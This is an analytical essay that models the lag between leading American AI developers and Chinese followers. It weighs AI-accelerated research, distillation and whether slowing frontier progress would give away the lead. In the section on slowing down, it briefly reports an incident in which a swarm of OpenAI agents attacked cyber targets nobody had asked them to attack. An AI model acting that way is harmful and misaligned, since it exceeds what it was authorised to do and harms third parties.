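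Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone looking at public models alone could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. Followers see only the public models, so they may underestimate how fast the leader is improving.

Readers can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, even measurements of how a leader's research is going would give a follower useful hints.

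Doubling overall progress would require AI to make researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To double the total from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three. Software progress needs both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of each, so tripling it with the same experimental compute takes nine times as much work.

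Cotra estimates this speed-up at four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten after accounting for the easiest ideas running out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. The figures are close, but self-reports are weak evidence, and Cotra considers the estimate very uncertain.

In the catch-up equation, raising g by a factor of 1.9, from 14 to 26.6 points, would lengthen the lag from seven months to about ten. With METR's lower factor of 1.4, the lag would be nine months. The gap in points would grow much more, from 8.2 to almost 23 with the 1.9 factor.

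However, followers can use AI in their research too. If h doubled along with g, the gap in points would double but the lag would stay at seven months. The lag would grow only if AI helped the leaders more than the followers. It probably does, because the leaders have better private models and more chips to run them on. Epoch AI wrote in April that this effect was noticeable but not yet decisive, and that it could eventually widen the gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. METR's findings suggest it may already be doing so.

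### Would slowing down give away the lead?

Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. One reason he gives is that AI's growing role in building its successors has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Another is an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

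Amodei wants outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination between companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with China. He does not propose a halt. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes laws that include speed limits on AI's role in improving itself. In it, he argues that a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also supports keeping American export controls.

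The obvious objection to slowing down is that Chinese developers would catch up while American companies held back. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic argues that a close race could go badly and describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without careful safety tests. In the other, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead after the US government has tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation.

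It is consistent to want both a bigger lead and a slowdown if the lead gives American companies time to spend on safety. But how much lead they would have after slowing down depends on how followers respond. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore argue that the right question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down without a deal with China, rather than how large it is today. To answer it, they divide Chinese capabilities into a part derived from the United States and a home-grown part based on domestic chips, talent and data.

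The equation shows why the answer matters. The three invented followers below all trail by seven months today, but they depend on copying to different degrees.

| Follower's own progress, h | k | Lag if the leader slows to 10 points a year | Time to draw level if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 1.47 | 6.5 months | 16 months |
| 7 points a year | 0.86 | about 4 months | 10 months |
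| 12 points a year | 0.24 | Follower overtakes after 34 months | 7.5 months |

A leader can slow down a lot without losing its lead to the first follower, but the last follower will eventually pass any leader that improves by less than 12 points a year. A leader can't tell from a follower's current lag which of them it is facing.

tilmanr and Schaeffer's two parts do not quite correspond to h and k. They count smuggled chips, bought RL environments and returning researchers as American contributions, but a smuggled chip keeps working even if American models stop improving. In the equation, it belongs in h. Only the contributions that run out as the gap closes, such as distillation, belong in k. A follower could therefore owe most of its ability to American resources and still overtake an American leader that slowed down.

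*America First* considers the extreme case in which Chinese progress depends entirely on American progress. It notes a tension between two common claims, that China might overtake the United States and that Chinese companies advance mainly by copying American models. If the second is true, slowing the public American models might slow everyone without a treaty, though the essay calls this speculation. In the equation, the extreme case is an h of zero, and the follower stays seven months behind however slowly the leader moves. The essay also acknowledges that Chinese teams are very capable and have invented important techniques, which makes an h of zero hard to believe, though a low one is possible.

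The less someone thinks followers depend on distillation, the riskier they should consider a slowdown. Lambert thinks that distillation is not a crucial factor in Chinese companies' post-training and that these companies have excellent RL systems. That implies that h is high and that a follower would keep advancing if the leaders slowed. The American agencies that call distillation the "critical core" of Chinese development should consider a slowdown much less risky. Someone who says both that Chinese companies mostly copy and that they would race past a slower leader needs to explain where the extra progress would come from, which could be more chips.

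Some safety measures would reduce the lead very little. If American companies with a ten-fold advantage in compute gave a tenth of their compute to safety work, they would still have a nine-fold advantage. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a ten-fold gap is worth one to two years of progress, so the lead would shrink by about two to five weeks. Limiting how fast models improve, as Amodei proposes, could shrink it far more.

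The lead Anthropic hopes for would be hard to achieve at the old rate of progress. With g at 14 and h at 7, k would have to fall by about 40% for a 12-month lag and 70% for a 24-month lag. If the leaders are now improving 1.9 times as fast and followers haven't sped up, a fall of about 14% in k would be enough for a 12-month lag. But a leader that then returned to its old rate would lose much of that advantage.

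A trial slowdown would not quickly show which kind of follower the leaders face. If the leaders slowed to 10 points a year, the three followers in the table would gain 12.1, 12.7 and 13.5 points in the first year. These gains are too close to tell apart, since the 90% confidence interval for Kimi K3's score is five points wide. Restricting access would be more informative. If the leaders kept gaining 14 points a year but k halved, the three would gain 9.8, 11.2 and 13.1 points. The leaders' defences of late 2026 roughly match this experiment, but the American chip rule began at almost the same time and would also reduce h.
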